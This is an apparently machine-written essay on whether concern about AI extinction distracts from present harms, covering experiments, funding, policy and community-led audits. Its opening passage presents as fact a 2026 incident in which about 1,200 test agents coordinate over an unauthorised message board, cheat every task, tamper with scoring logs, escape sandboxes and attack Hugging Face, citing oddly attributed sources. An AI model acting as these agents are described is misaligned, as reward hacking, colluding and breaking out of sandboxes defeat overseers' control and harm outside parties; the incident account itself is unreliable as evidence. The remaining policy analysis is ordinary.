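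The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is among the best evidence so far that AI agents can escape their developers' control. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they focused on 7 to 13 July.

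*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of about 1,200 agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it apart from the others, but the agents communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

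METR found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. At least one agent called the activity malicious and declined to take part.

The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact their report. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Since the findings embarrassed OpenAI, there is little reason to think it invented them to impress customers.

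The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Loss of control is therefore no longer pure speculation, since agents have coordinated against their developer's wishes, broken out of a test and attacked another company.

But to cause human extinction, AI agents would also have to keep operating after people tried to shut them down, pursue something incompatible with human survival, gain the means to kill billions of people, and defeat everyone who tried to stop them. The attack is evidence that agents can evade controls for a few days. It is much weaker evidence that they could survive a determined shutdown, and almost no evidence that they could kill everyone.

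METR had studied the shutdown question earlier in the year, when it assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of that assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them highly resistant to an active shutdown. Later models may be more capable, so the finding needs regular checking.

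The attack also doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. They seem to have been trying to score well on a test, which is a dangerous form of reward hacking. Someone who fears extinction will see a system that broke rules and attacked outsiders to reach its target. Gebru could also accurately describe the same events as a company running a faulty product without adequate safeguards, and say the company should be liable.

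More evidence could help decide between these views. METR wants companies to record such incidents and independent researchers to examine the worst ones, including how training produced the behaviour. If investigators found that agents tried to avoid shutdown across many unrelated tasks, the case for expecting worse behaviour would be much stronger. If the behaviour appeared only in badly designed hacking tests, Gebru's description would seem more accurate.

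### How critics responded

In October, after the attack, Gebru still called claims of existential risk overblown. In a CNN interview reported by Fakti.bg, she also objected to treating AI primarily as a matter of national security, because officials could then take decisions about it away from the public.

In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher formerly at Google, said people should focus on evidence rather than one possible future event. She recalled that Altman had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, though it now seems "a quaint memory". That is a fair warning about false alarms, but GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so we can infer little from its harmlessness about agents that can break into another company's computers. Hooker also asked who would control a slowdown. If a few large companies set the pace, she said, everyone else would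 have less access to the technology.

The Nation's article takes the danger more seriously. It says that researchers' fears can't be completely dismissed as fearmongering, and calls for governments to nationalise AI companies and create an international system to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading. But it argues that the real threat now comes from AI that does exactly what people tell it, and gives the reported use of Lavender in Gaza as its main example. If the intelligence officers' account is accurate, better methods of keeping AI under human control would not have changed what the commanders decided.

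## Does concern about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that widespread discussion of extinction takes attention and money away from other problems. This is a causal claim, separate from the question of whether extinction deserves priority. Evidence could settle it in principle, but both sides have mostly asserted their answer without offering any.

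### Where the argument comes from

The argument predates the current AI boom. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in 2022, already worried that stories about superintelligence could distract people from more pressing issues. The argument became prominent in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in support, and the paper's authors objected, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

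DAIR (2023) replied to the letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But they thought the letter steered discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought that companies should answer for what their chatbots write, and that talk of digital minds shifts the blame, because people who picture a chatbot as a mind may hold the chatbot responsible instead.

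Later that year, Joy Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Deborah Raji said that science-fiction stories distract people from problems they could start working on today. In 2025, Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff repeatedly said that talk of an AI takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025).

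Few people who make the argument explain how one concern would crowd out another. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues do, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by pointing out that attention and resources are finite. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't study every risk, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so one frightening subject can dominate. Rules written with superintelligence in mind may also be wrong for other problems. Limits on releasing models openly might help contain a dangerous system, but they could make it harder to inspect models or prevent monopolies.

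Richards and colleagues add that prioritising existential risk may hamper work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. Limited attention can't explain this asymmetry, because if a committee has time for only one hearing, a hearing on biased lending displaces one on runaway AI, and vice versa. Their claim depends on their further belief that solving today's problems would also do much to prevent extinction.

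Executives make the argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction. Their companies build AI models and would presumably rather avoid rules aimed at catastrophe. This interest doesn't make them wrong, but the argument can serve companies as well as their critics.

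Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On their reading, critics think talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

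Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that extinction talk causes any of these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the fear of extinction. One of them, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from the side under criticism. Their point about ChatGPT is still a good one, because anyone who blames extinction talk for a change after 2022 has to separate its effects from those of everything else ChatGPT set off.

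The argument is easier to test as separate claims about whether a focus on extinction diverts public concern, money, researchers' effort or lawmakers' time from present harms.

### Do the warnings make people care less about other harms?

The best experimental evidence so far concerns the public and comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The paper reports three online studies, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

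Hoes and Gilardi gave one group five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

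Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the headlines changed those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
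| AI's capability to cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But five of the six changes in the table are increases, and people in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

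Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, luck alone would produce three or four positive results. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, with a P value of 0.051. It then vanished in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them about every kind of outcome instead of one chosen at random. The third study is therefore the better guide. (Of the increases, only the 0.18 survived the correction.)

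The article's title claims more than this. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. No other team appears to have published a replication or a formal reply.

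The experiment has other limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also already lived through a year of extinction stories. And the immediate harms ranged from bias to job losses, so a participant could become more worried about her job and less worried about racial discrimination without any change in her overall rating.

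Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but points the same way. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of Google searches, Twitter followers and grants. Its author works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side. Searches for most of the AI ethics researchers and organisations it tracked stayed about level or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. In a simple statistical model, more interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright, but for most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

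The model assumes that no hidden factor influences both kinds of search, which the author concedes is false. He considered each piece of his evidence weak on its own. He also found that several critics, including Emily Bender and Whittaker, gained followers faster during the wave of warnings. That may only mean that journalists wanted someone to disagree with Geoffrey Hinton, and a critic who spends her interview rebutting predictions of doom isn't using her audience to discuss wrongful arrests.

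Concern about extinction may never have held enough public attention to draw much away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. In August 2025, news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot produced a far larger surge of searches for "AI suicide".

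News stories also put more emphasis than research papers on tangible problems, such as misuse, misinformation, and economic and environmental damage, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites an OECD paper that found rising coverage of synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud, and job losses. Neither summary singles out discrimination. If racial bias gets little news coverage, stories about fraud and deepfakes may be displacing it more than stories about extinction are.

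### Why a survey can't settle the rest

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. It draws this distinction because a newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and present harms, while a committee chair with one free hearing date has to choose. The chair also hears from lobbyists and expert advisers over several years, which is very different from reading five headlines. The review contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

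Institutions may also find extinction a convenient subject. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points out that almost everyone agrees humanity should survive, so a focus on survival seems neutral even though it directs attention to imagined catastrophes. It is easier for a minister to promise to prevent extinction than to promise to stop police using a biased system, because the second promise means arguing with the police.

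### Did the money move?

The 2023 analysis looked at two large American foundations that support AI ethics, Ford and MacArthur. Three of the grants they made in 2021 had a successor in 2023, from the same foundation to the same organisation:

| Foundation and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years | $114,000 to $443,000 |
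| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years | $333,000 to $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years | $350,000 over two years | $100,000 to $175,000 |

All three organisations received more money per year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but gave no deadline.

These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but little else. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the 2023 figures may partly reflect decisions made before the warnings, a limitation noted in the analysis. MacArthur gave DAIR $1 million in 2021, but no 2023 grant from MacArthur to DAIR is listed.

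More recent figures are incomplete. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on existential risk from AI, invited applications for about $40 million of grants for technical safety research. That October ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years on giving people more say over the technology. The $500 million also has to cover education, culture, jobs and democracy, and the $40 million was for only one of Open Philanthropy's programmes, so the two sums don't show which field has more money. A full comparison would also need company budgets, which are not public.

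To show that concern about extinction diverts money, critics would have to identify donors who would otherwise have funded work on present harms, which funding totals can't do. Open Philanthropy follows effective altruism, and if it weren't concerned about AI, it would probably have spent the money on malaria, pandemics or farm animals. The Ford Foundation funded civil rights groups long before anyone asked it to consider risks from superintelligence. As long as the two fields rely on such different donors, one can grow a lot without taking money from the other.

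Diversion is more plausible inside a company, where an ethics team and a safety team draw on the same budget. Reports of companies cutting their ethics teams while paying for safety research fit this explanation. They also fit a simpler one, that managers got rid of people who criticised their products. Google pushed Timnit Gebru out in 2020, more than two years before extinction became a mainstream subject. Someone with access to financial records could check whether the companies that hired the most safety researchers also cut their ethics staff the most.

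### Would researchers otherwise have studied discrimination?

At the conferences Silva and Oduro counted, ethics kept its share of papers, so safety grew mostly at the expense of general machine learning.

Safety research could have kept ethics research from growing even if ethics' share of papers held steady. The conferences accepted 1,282 safety papers in 2025 and, judging by the percentages, roughly 1,000 to 1,400 on ethics. If one in five of the safety papers came from a team that would otherwise have studied ethics, there would have been about 250 more ethics papers without that shift, a substantial increase.

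But one in five seems too high. More than a third of the safety papers were about interpretability, and people who enjoy that kind of problem would more likely have moved to another technical topic than to studying AI in welfare offices or police line-ups. The two fields probably compete more for students who want to do good and haven't yet chosen a subject, because much of the career advice they find comes from people who put extinction first. Researchers could test this by comparing applicants who just got a place on a safety fellowship with those who just missed one. If many of the second group went on to audit hiring software or benefits systems, the fellowships would be drawing talent from that work.

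The choice of topic can also affect which techniques researchers develop. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede that some trade-offs exist. Somebody worried about current harms might want to remove bias and toxic language from the training data, which somebody worried about extinction might consider ineffective. A laboratory with one data team could have to choose between these priorities.

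### Did governments change the subject?

The clearest case of crowding out is Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or job losses, but thought existing international and national processes could handle these better. Swoboda and colleagues find this focus reasonable, and compare it to a climate summit that concentrates on global warming and leaves out habitat loss. The comparison works if somebody else is dealing with the omitted problem.

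The House of Lords, by contrast, said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks cited were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. These are all present dangers, but the list omits racial discrimination. The article argues that neither side of the debate deals properly with harm to the global South.

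Swoboda and colleagues argued that politicians had not lost interest in current harms. They cited Joe Biden's executive order, which covered bias and fraud, and California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Both examples are weaker evidence now, because Donald Trump revoked the order and the same governor signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025.

But the later changes don't fit the distraction argument well either. If concern about extinction had displaced work on bias in Washington, safety should have gained the support that work on bias lost, but the word "safety" fell out of favour there too. The president had campaigned against diversity programmes, so concern about extinction isn't needed to explain his position. In Britain, national security explains the AI institute's new remit at least as well as fear of extinction does.

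Two cases are stronger evidence that concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. The EU's code for general-purpose models made assessing the risk of discrimination optional but kept assessing loss of control compulsory, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped its section on bias. No partisan campaign explains either decision. In both cases the drafters could cover a limited number of topics and chose to focus on the most capable models. They could say that other laws or reports cover bias. The harm from leaving it out therefore depends on how well those work, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses such as hiring.

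Legislatures with more time don't seem to face the same choice. Illinois has passed both a law against discriminatory hiring software and one that requires audits for catastrophic risk, which shows that lawmakers can address both concerns. It is weak evidence that one concern helps the other, since a state inclined to regulate technology will tend to pass both kinds of law.

### Could the two concerns help each other?

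Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has changed his mind about the distraction argument. In 2023 he said that long-term concerns had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert attention from present harms", as quoted in Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking About What Could Go*. After Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared in 2025, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also no longer believed that concern about extinction had crowded out other harms in policy. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's lobbying since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

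Some people who fear extinction make the reverse accusation, that campaigns against bias have undermined warnings about catastrophe. They say the Trump administration came to associate the word "safety" with those campaigns and so stopped listening to the warnings. If they are right, the two concerns can hurt each other by association, even when they aren't competing for attention.

Messages about present harms may also be better at getting people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last.

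According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. A forced choice ranks messages without showing whether any of them works, and nobody had to sign anything. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they warn that they tested only a few of the many possible messages.

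The researchers hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, and that these rules will later help to prevent catastrophes. This nearly reverses the distraction argument, because concern about present harms would help to reduce the risk of extinction. They admit that the campaign could lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

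Critics who work on race and gender should be wary of this plan, because the present harms that move most voters are not necessarily the ones that fall on marginalised communities. Messages about inequality did poorly too, except among people aged 25 to 34, who responded to them more strongly than to any other theme. A movement built on concern about jobs and children might win audits of companion chatbots but do nothing about police face recognition.

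### Verdicts on the four claims

**Public concern.** Extinction warnings probably don't make people care less about present harms in general. This is the best-tested of the four claims, but nobody has tested it over several years or for racial discrimination.

The claim that concern about extinction draws money away from work on present harms is unproven. It is unlikely to be true of charitable foundations, because the two fields mostly have different donors. It could well be true inside AI companies, but only the companies have the records that would show it.

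AI safety research has not reduced the amount of AI ethics research at the main conferences. It may have attracted some students who would otherwise have studied discrimination, but their number is unknown and probably small compared with the growth of either field.

On policy, the critics are partly right. When a summit, report or code of practice had room for only a few subjects, organisers and drafters focused on the most capable models gave bias a minor place or left it out. The larger policy reversals in the United States and Britain have better explanations than concern about extinction, and would probably have happened without it.

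## What would AI safety do differently if these harms were central?

A safety institute that accepted all of the critics' arguments would still have to decide what to test, who should run the tests, and what would justify stopping a product. Researchers, workers and campaigners have tried several approaches, mostly outside AI safety in the narrow sense.

### Testing more than the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) proposed testing AI in three layers. Capability tests examine the model and its data in isolation, human interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. All thirteen authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them, William Isaac, had co-written *Decolonial AI*.

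Suppose a welfare office uses a language model to summarise phone interviews with claimants. To test capability, the institute would run recorded interviews through the model and count the summaries that get an important fact wrong, such as a claimant's rent. It would do this separately for women and men and for speakers of different dialects. It would also watch caseworkers at work to see whether they go back to the recording when a summary looks odd, because even a fairly accurate model could hurt people if caseworkers never check it. For the systemic layer, it would compare offices that adopted the model with offices that didn't, and count the people who lost payments, appealed or stopped claiming.

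Few evaluators worked this way in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues collected every relevant evaluation they and their reviewers knew of, and found that most tested only capabilities. They counted 83 evaluations of stereotypes and other harms of representation, but several tested for discrimination only by binary gender or skin colour, leaving out disability, age, religion and class.

Other papers have since taken up the idea, including *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which is about disagreement among data labellers. According to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Microsoft's frontier framework also acknowledges that harm comes from how AI interacts with people and society, though acknowledging this is much easier for a company than testing for it.

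*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) used the three layers to sort the causes of 499 reported incidents. It found 301 failures in how people used a system, most of them malicious, and 118 in how developers had built or tested it. Failures of use mostly harmed people who had not used the system themselves, such as a woman whose face somebody put into pornography. The paper concludes that capability tests mainly protect a system's users.

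Li and colleagues took their incidents from public databases, which record single events and favour sensational ones. A hospital algorithm that passes over Black patients for years would hardly show up there. They also grouped victims as individuals, organisations, communities or society, rather than by race or gender.

There is some direct evidence that the layers give different answers. NIST, the US standards institute, ran a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for everyday tasks. Testers gave them fixed prompts, attacked them, and let people use them normally. *Reality Check* (2025) calls this last method field testing and describes it as observing people over several sessions in semi-controlled conditions. NIST (2025) gives these example scores, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

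| Application | Fixed prompts | Attacks | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts made two of the applications look safer than they were in normal use, and the third look more dangerous. But the testers used only three to eight prompts per task, so a longer list might have matched normal use more closely.

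The people using the travel and meal planners also reported less risk than the professional annotators who read the same kind of conversation. The two groups answered different questions, so this is only weak evidence that users overlook risks. Still, a traveller can't easily tell that a bus route doesn't exist before trying to use it.

NIST hopes field testing will show "for whom" a system does good or harm, but its example scores aren't split by race or sex. Its pilot used a meal planner as a stand-in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. A recipe that ignores a nut allergy is a very different harm from a stopped benefit payment, so the pilot is better evidence for the method than for what it would find in a welfare office.

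The systemic layer has a more basic weakness. Weidinger and colleagues say its effects may be unknown until after release, so evaluators have to rely on forecasts and comparisons with older technology. Developers also have little reason to pay for tests that protect people who aren't their customers, and Li and colleagues think outside bodies will have to require or reward such tests.

### Audits led by the people affected

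In a community-led audit, the people who suspect a harm choose the question, which an expert would choose in an ordinary audit. They also gather the evidence and decide what to demand, with help from an analyst.

Workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery service, did this in 2020. The company had paid $5 per order plus 7.5% of its value, then brought in a new formula that it didn't explain. Willy Solis, a Shipt worker, suspected a pay cut. He and Dana Calacci, a researcher at MIT, set up a service that let workers text in screenshots of their pay. A program read the amounts and compared them with what the old formula would have paid. More than 200 workers took part, and about 40% of them had lost at least a tenth of their pay. Nobody could have seen that pattern from one person's receipts. However, the workers had volunteered, so the 40% may not hold for all of Shipt's workforce. The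 company didn't bring back the old formula.

Campaigners in Los Angeles got further with Operation LASER, a police programme that gave people points for things such as past arrests and recent contacts with police, then kept watch on those with the most. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a residents' group, sued for the records, published its own report in 2018 and pressed for an official review. The police department's inspector general found that nearly half of the people labelled chronic offenders had at most one arrest for violent crime. The residents' work started the process, but it took an official with access to the whole database to establish that figure. The police ended the programme in 2019.

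Members of the public who are invited to test a system may find faults that engineers miss, but they can't decide that it's the wrong product to build. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise in which people from many backgrounds attacked office software from four AI companies or other model owners. The organisers picked the testers from the top 30 scorers in NIST's pilot and gave them six categories of risk to test.

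### Power over design, including the power to refuse

Participatory design involves the people a system will affect in decisions about it before anyone builds it. In a careful version, the organisers pay the participants, let them define the problem, show them options that include building no software, and agree in advance what happens if they say no.

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, described a "ladder" of participation that runs from manipulation, through consultation, to citizen control. Organisers often skip that last step. Arnstein thought consultation without power let officials claim they had heard everyone while changing nothing.

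Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud shows the difference. The city consulted a council that included people on benefits, who objected to the whole idea, but it went ahead. An early version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so engineers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 pilot with real applicants, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. The city then abandoned it.

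The council was right that the project should stop, though its members couldn't have predicted that particular result. If they had held a veto, the city would have saved several hundred thousand euros and spared some applicants a needless investigation. But it would have learned less about whether the adjustment worked. And a veto isn't obviously fair to taxpayers or to other claimants, who also have a stake in how the city finds fraud.

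Consultation can also become unpaid work. A company that needs disabled testers may repeatedly ask the same few people for an afternoon of their time, then cite their attendance as approval. Paying them would not prevent this false claim of approval, so organisers could also publish each objection with their answer to it and let participants withdraw their names.

It is harder to know who speaks for a group. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did. Someone with that view might still oppose Operation LASER, but a campaign group can't assume so. Choosing some participants at random would bring in people who don't join campaigns, but also people who have never had any trouble with the system. An institute would probably want both campaigners and randomly chosen participants, and should report their disagreements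 instead of averaging them.

### Te Hiku Media and control of data

A community that owns the data can refuse a particular use of it without waiting for anyone to consult them. The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to tribes in the far north of New Zealand. Well into the twentieth century, schools there had punished children for speaking Māori. The station's archive held recordings of elders who had grown up with the language, and staff wanted software to transcribe the recordings.

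In 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read Māori phrases aloud. Within ten days about 2,500 people had contributed more than 300 hours of labelled speech, which Te Hiku used to train a speech recognition model. Te Hiku reports that its model now transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy.

Te Hiku refused to sell the recordings. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which it is the data's caretaker rather than its owner. Anyone who uses the data must respect Māori values, stay within what contributors agreed to and pass benefits back to Māori people.

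This answers two of the critics' complaints. Māori speakers got a tool that large companies had little commercial reason to build, and they kept some say over whether others could use the same recordings to build a surveillance system. It also shows that local control doesn't require working alone, since Te Hiku used open-source software and later worked with NVIDIA.

But a licence doesn't bind a company that can get recordings elsewhere without asking permission. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on audio from the web, including more than 1,000 hours that it classed as Māori, and Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori speakers. Speakers of other languages may also find the approach hard to copy. About 186,000 people could hold an everyday conversation in Māori at the 2018 census, and Te Hiku already had a radio audience to appeal to. A community of 500 speakers could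 control its recordings just as strictly and never have enough of them to train a good model.

### A threshold for unequal error

Frontier safety frameworks work by thresholds, and most of them have none for discrimination. For the welfare office's interview software, one might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Groups | Women and men with four ways of speaking: standard American English, African American English, English with a Spanish accent, and speech affected by disability |
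| Metric | The share of interviews whose summary gets wrong a fact that could change a payment |
| Trigger | A group's error rate is at least two percentage points above that of a comparison group chosen in advance, and the difference is statistically significant |
| Required action | Benefit offices stop using the model, staff review past decisions for that group, and use resumes only after an independent retest |

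Each part involves a judgement that affected people could help make. A gap of two percentage points suits errors that a caseworker can correct. For face searches, where an error can mean jail, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% would matter a lot but wouldn't reach the trigger, so a ratio would work better. The rule should also forbid developers from closing the gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best.

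The developer then has to test enough people. Suppose the model errs on 2% of one group and 4% of another. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding one that is (the power). The number of people they need in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by luck. The size of the gap is squared, so small gaps need far more people than large ones:

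| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% and 6% | about 375 |
| 2% and 8% | about 205 |

With eight groups, the developer needs more than 9,000 people. Comparing seven groups with the eighth also takes seven tests, and if the model treats everyone alike, at least one test will give a false alarm roughly 30% of the time. A standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 1,800 people per group.

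A small community can't supply enough participants. If only 100 people with speech affected by a stroke take part, the testers should expect about four errors, against two among 100 people in the comparison group. They would detect that gap at best about one time in eight. A developer could then truthfully report "no significant difference" for a model that fails these people twice as often. Asking each person for ten recordings helps less than recruiting ten times as many people, because a model that gets one of a person's recordings wrong will tend to get their others wrong too.

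If the comparison group is very large, the smaller group needs only about 480 people. Another remedy is for the institute to require the developer to show that the error rate is low, instead of requiring the testers to show a gap. Testing 75 people without a single error would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 4%. Until the developer can show this, a caseworker would listen to every interview with someone from that group. This would cost the office money, but without it the claimants would bear the risk that the error rate is high.

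### Would a wider mandate weaken work on catastrophes?

Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe will object that a safety institute has few people who can test an unreleased model, and that work on interview summaries would leave them less time to check whether the model can break into a hospital's computers. If models often crossed the thresholds for discrimination, managers might also get used to overriding thresholds in general, including the one for biological weapons.

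The second worry is easier to address. An unequal error rate should stop a model from being used for a particular purpose, such as benefit interviews, while a dangerous capability may have to stop it from being used at all. A framework can treat these as separate triggers and put different people in charge of each.

The shortage of staff is a real problem, but a smaller one than it seems, because recruiting dialect speakers and interviewing caseworkers takes different skills from testing for cyberattacks, and an institute can hire separately for each. If a government won't fund both, the institute could concentrate on dangers that only its experts can assess and share its access to models with another body that tests for bias. Critics would get the tests, though not under the name "safety". That would be a good outcome for a claimant whose rent the model gets wrong, but it would leave the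 narrow field's priorities unchanged.

### One field or two?

Roytburg and Miller propose three ways to join safety and ethics research. Shared benchmarks would require a model to resist attacks and treat groups fairly in the same test. Joint conferences would have mixed panels of reviewers, and some sessions would require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Researchers would also combine the two fields' methods. Auditors could use interpretability to learn why a model discriminates, and safety researchers could use participatory design to find out which "human values" a model should follow.

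Combining methods is the most promising of these because it has already worked. Karvonen and Marks, who showed how realistic prompts bring back bias in hiring, also applied a safety technique to this ethics problem. They found the parts of the models' internal calculations that track race and gender and removed their influence, after which the gap in interview rates typically fell below one percentage point.

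Shared benchmarks are riskier because, if a developer can combine both results into one score, a strong defence against attacks could offset poor treatment of Black users. The benchmark would need a separate pass mark for each result. As for joint conferences, Roytburg and Miller admit that even the association they addressed tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

Silva and Oduro don't want their findings read as a case for absorbing research on race into AI safety "on safety's existing terms", which is the main danger of joining the two fields. They don't argue for keeping the fields separate, but their data lend some support to that position. Of the 77 papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% drew on evidence from participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits. Safety papers rarely used any of these. A researcher who moved into safety might find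 that reviewers wanted a benchmark score instead of her interviews with people in Detroit. She could also come to depend on grants from the companies she studies.

Müller and Spielkamp go further, saying that real dialogue is impossible as long as longtermist calculations dominate. They prefer to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights, with varied groups taking part. Their objection is fair against a funder who bases every decision on longtermist calculations, but it doesn't fit an engineer who wants to know why a model gives deceptive answers and may never have thought about the far future. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that problems such as resistance to attacks matter for both present and future systems, and they want a field with room for people with different motives.

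The two strategies conflict mainly over who chooses the research questions, and less over tools. Researchers who study race can use interpretability methods and demand access to unreleased models without letting a safety institute set their agenda. To stay independent, they need their own funders and journals, which DAIR and the ethics conferences partly provide. Separating completely from AI safety would exclude them from companies' decisions about which models to release, but merging completely would put them in a field that is currently much better at measuring models than at listening to people.

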